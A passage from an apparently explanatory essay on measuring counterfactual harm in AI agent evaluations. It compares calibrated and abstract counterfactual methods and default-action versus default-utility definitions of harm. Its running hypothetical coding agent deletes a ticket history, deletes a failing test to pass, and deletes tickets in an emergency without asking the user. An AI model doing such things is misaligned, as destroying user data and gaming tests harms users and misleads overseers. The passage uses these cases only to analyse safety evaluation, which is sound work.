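They did measure results on open text, in two tasks. In the first, they altered GPT-2 XL internally so that biographies it would have written about men were about women instead, and checked whether the person's profession stayed the same. In the second, they changed the last token of a prompt based on a Reddit comment and checked the emotion of the continuation. The table shows how often the most likely label changed.

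| Task and model | Source of the labels | Abstract counterfactuals | Token method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, GPT-2 XL | Trained classifier | 4% | 40% |
| Biographies, GPT-2 XL | Language model | 12% | 38% |
| Comments, GPT-2 XL | Trained classifier | 2% | 32% |
| Comments, GPT-2 XL | Language model | 27% | 54% |
| Comments, Llama 3.2 1B | Trained classifier | 5% | 37% |
| Comments, Llama 3.2 1B | Language model | 41% | 67% |

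The method preserved the label, as designed. The experiments had no true counterfactuals to compare with, so they could not test whether preserving the label gives the correct one. A different last word might well have changed the emotion of a comment.

For the coding agent, the answer depends on whether deleting the tickets is labelled "frees disk space" or "destroys data". With a half-empty disk, the first label favours other ways of freeing space, such as clearing a cache, and the second favours other destructive commands.

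### Calibrated counterfactuals

Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026), in *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, did have true answers to compare with. In their system, an operator asks for a certain configuration of a 5G base station. A Llama 3 8B agent turns the request into settings, the network returns measurements of speed and delay, and the agent writes a report. Afterwards, the operator may want to know what report a different request would have produced.

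The system records the Gumbel noise used to sample the agent's tokens, so it doesn't have to infer that noise. The network's noise is hidden, so a neural network trained on simulator runs estimates it from the settings and measurements of the original run. The system then replays the agent on the new request with the recorded token noise, runs the simulator with the estimated network noise, and has the agent write a new report.

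A detailed emulator replaced the real network, and the simulator was a simplified version of that emulator. To get the true counterfactual, the researchers reran the emulator on the new request with the same random seed. The table compares the method with two fresh runs that ignored the original run. For the last column, GPT-4 chose the report closest to the true one in 100 test cases.

| Method | Mean error in speed | Mean error in delay | Chosen as closest |
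|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual, in the simulator | 0.15 | 0.35 | 92% |
| Fresh run, in the emulator | 0.28 | 0.52 | 8% |
| Fresh run, in the simulator | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0% |

The counterfactual was closer than a fresh run of the emulator, even though it came from a cruder model of the network. Recovering the chance events of the original run mattered more here than simulating the network in detail.

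Farzaneh and colleagues add a guarantee by producing a set of possible reports. The system keeps generating candidates, accepts those that are good enough and different enough from the ones it already has, and stops when its best candidate scores highly. It sets the three thresholds on a calibration set of cases with known counterfactuals. If R is the probability that a set contains no acceptable report, the guarantee is

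P(R ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

where ε is the failure rate the operator will tolerate and δ is the chance that the calibration data were misleading. If no thresholds pass the test, the system returns no set.

With δ at 0.05, certifying one choice of thresholds that never failed during calibration takes 29 cases when ε is 10 per cent and 299 when ε is 1 per cent. The same number of forks is needed to see a side effect of frequency ε. If the system tries 100 choices and divides δ equally among them, it needs 73 cases when ε is 10 per cent. Any failures during calibration raise these numbers.

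Farzaneh and colleagues used 150 cases for calibration and 150 for testing, and the average failure rate followed the target closely. They also tried calibration sets of 5 to 100 cases, with the target fixed at 50 per cent, which is far too loose for most safety purposes. The failure rate stayed just below the target at every size. Larger sets mainly reduced the number of unnecessary candidates the system generated, as did a more realistic simulator.

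The guarantee holds on average over cases like those in the calibration set, so it gives little assurance about a single unusual case. It also depends on the judgements used in calibration. A language model decided which reports were acceptable, and the "true" counterfactuals depend on the assumption that a different request would have been run with the same random seed. A live network can't be rerun to supply such data.

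An evaluator of the coding agent could build a calibration set from forks with shared seeds. The method would then be most useful for past runs that left a log but no snapshot, because with a snapshot it is simpler to run the alternative. Neither approach covers the people who receive the agent's mail.

### Default action or default utility

So far the default action has been doing nothing, or giving no treatment. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, instead propose a default utility, a level of well-being that the person can reasonably expect. An action harms someone if it leaves them below this level and if choosing it over some alternative caused them to end up with this outcome instead of a better one. A customer who doesn't tip leaves the waiter worse off than one who does in any country, but in their view this harms the waiter only where waiters expect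 tips, as in the United States.

One objection to using a default action is that the default itself can never count as harmful, because it is compared with itself. If the default is standard treatment and a doctor prescribes the standard medicine, the harm is zero even if the patient has a rare and terrible reaction. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a point of comparison and carries no moral approval. To find out what the medicine did, one would compare it with no medicine.

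The two sides also disagree about losses that would have happened anyway. Suppose the coding agent deletes the ticket history at 1:50, and a clean-up job would have deleted it at 2:00. By 2:10 the history is gone with or without the agent, so a plain comparison with doing nothing shows no harm. Beckers and colleagues allow the comparison to keep some facts as they actually were. The clean-up job deleted nothing, because there was nothing left to delete. If we hold that fact fixed, the history would have survived without the agent, so the agent caused the loss.

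Richens and colleagues can reach the same verdict by ignoring any effect of the agent that passes through the clean-up job. Beckers and colleagues object that this lets the analyst choose which paths to ignore without a principle for choosing. Richens and colleagues reply that the choice depends on the question being asked, and that using a single formula for every case gives wrong answers. In their counterexample, an officer doesn't swim out to a drowning soldier. One sniper would have shot the soldier if the officer had tried, and another shoots him because the officer doesn't, so the soldier dies either way. But if we hold fixed that the first sniper didn't shoot, the soldier would have survived a rescue attempt, so the officer is to blame under the rival definition.

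Both definitions need a judgement from outside the model, about either the default action or the default utility. The default action is more practical for a sandbox, because an evaluator can run it in a forked copy. The definition that uses a default utility requires a search through alternative actions and sets of facts to hold fixed. Beckers and colleagues expect this search to be manageable because models of harm will have few variables, but just 20 yes-or-no facts about the container give about a million such sets.

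### The default for a coding agent

Because the user gave the agent a job, doing nothing may be the wrong default, even though it is the obvious one. Richens and colleagues describe a shop clerk who withholds golf clubs that a customer has already paid for. The clerk harms the customer, but a friend who decides against giving the clubs as a present does not. A coding agent that leaves the rounding test failing is arguably more like the clerk. The next table gives invented utilities for the billing program's users and compares each result with two defaults.

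| What the agent does | Users' utility | Harm compared with doing nothing | Harm compared with a careful repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs the rounding carefully | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Does nothing | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Deletes the failing test | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Repairs the rounding but deletes the tickets | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

If the default is a careful repair, an agent that can't find the fault scores 0.4 for harm, which is higher than the agent that deletes the tickets scores when the default is doing nothing. The careful-repair default therefore counts incompetence as damage. For a safety evaluation, doing nothing is the better default, with task success scored separately. If a benchmark supplies a worked solution, as Terminal-Bench does, an evaluator can also run that solution in another fork and report harm relative to both defaults.

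Doing nothing can be too lenient a baseline in an emergency. Suppose the disk is about to overflow and corrupt the ticket database, and the agent deletes half the tickets to prevent it. The deletion causes no harm compared with doing nothing, but it causes needless harm compared with asking the user, who would have moved some files instead. Beckers and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a self-driving car steers into a fence to avoid a worse crash and the injured driver insists that it should have alerted him. Asking was a real option only if the user would have answered in time.

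### Verdicts for the container

Counterfactual harm cannot be applied to the coding agent's container until someone chooses a default action and a utility function for the people affected. After that, it can be calculated exactly for effects inside a sandbox that is fully deterministic and fully copied.

In an ordinary container, counterfactual harm is an **estimate**, given as a range calculated from forks. The range is narrow for losses that hardly ever happen without the agent, such as the ticket history, but it can be too wide to be useful for losses such as the missing report. A single figure from copies that share a seed is a **substitute** unless the original programs used that seed.

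Abstract counterfactuals are a **substitute**, because the chosen labels and assumed noise determine the answer. Calibrated counterfactuals are an **estimate** of what a rerun with the same seed would show, for the kinds of cases where the evaluator can collect such reruns.
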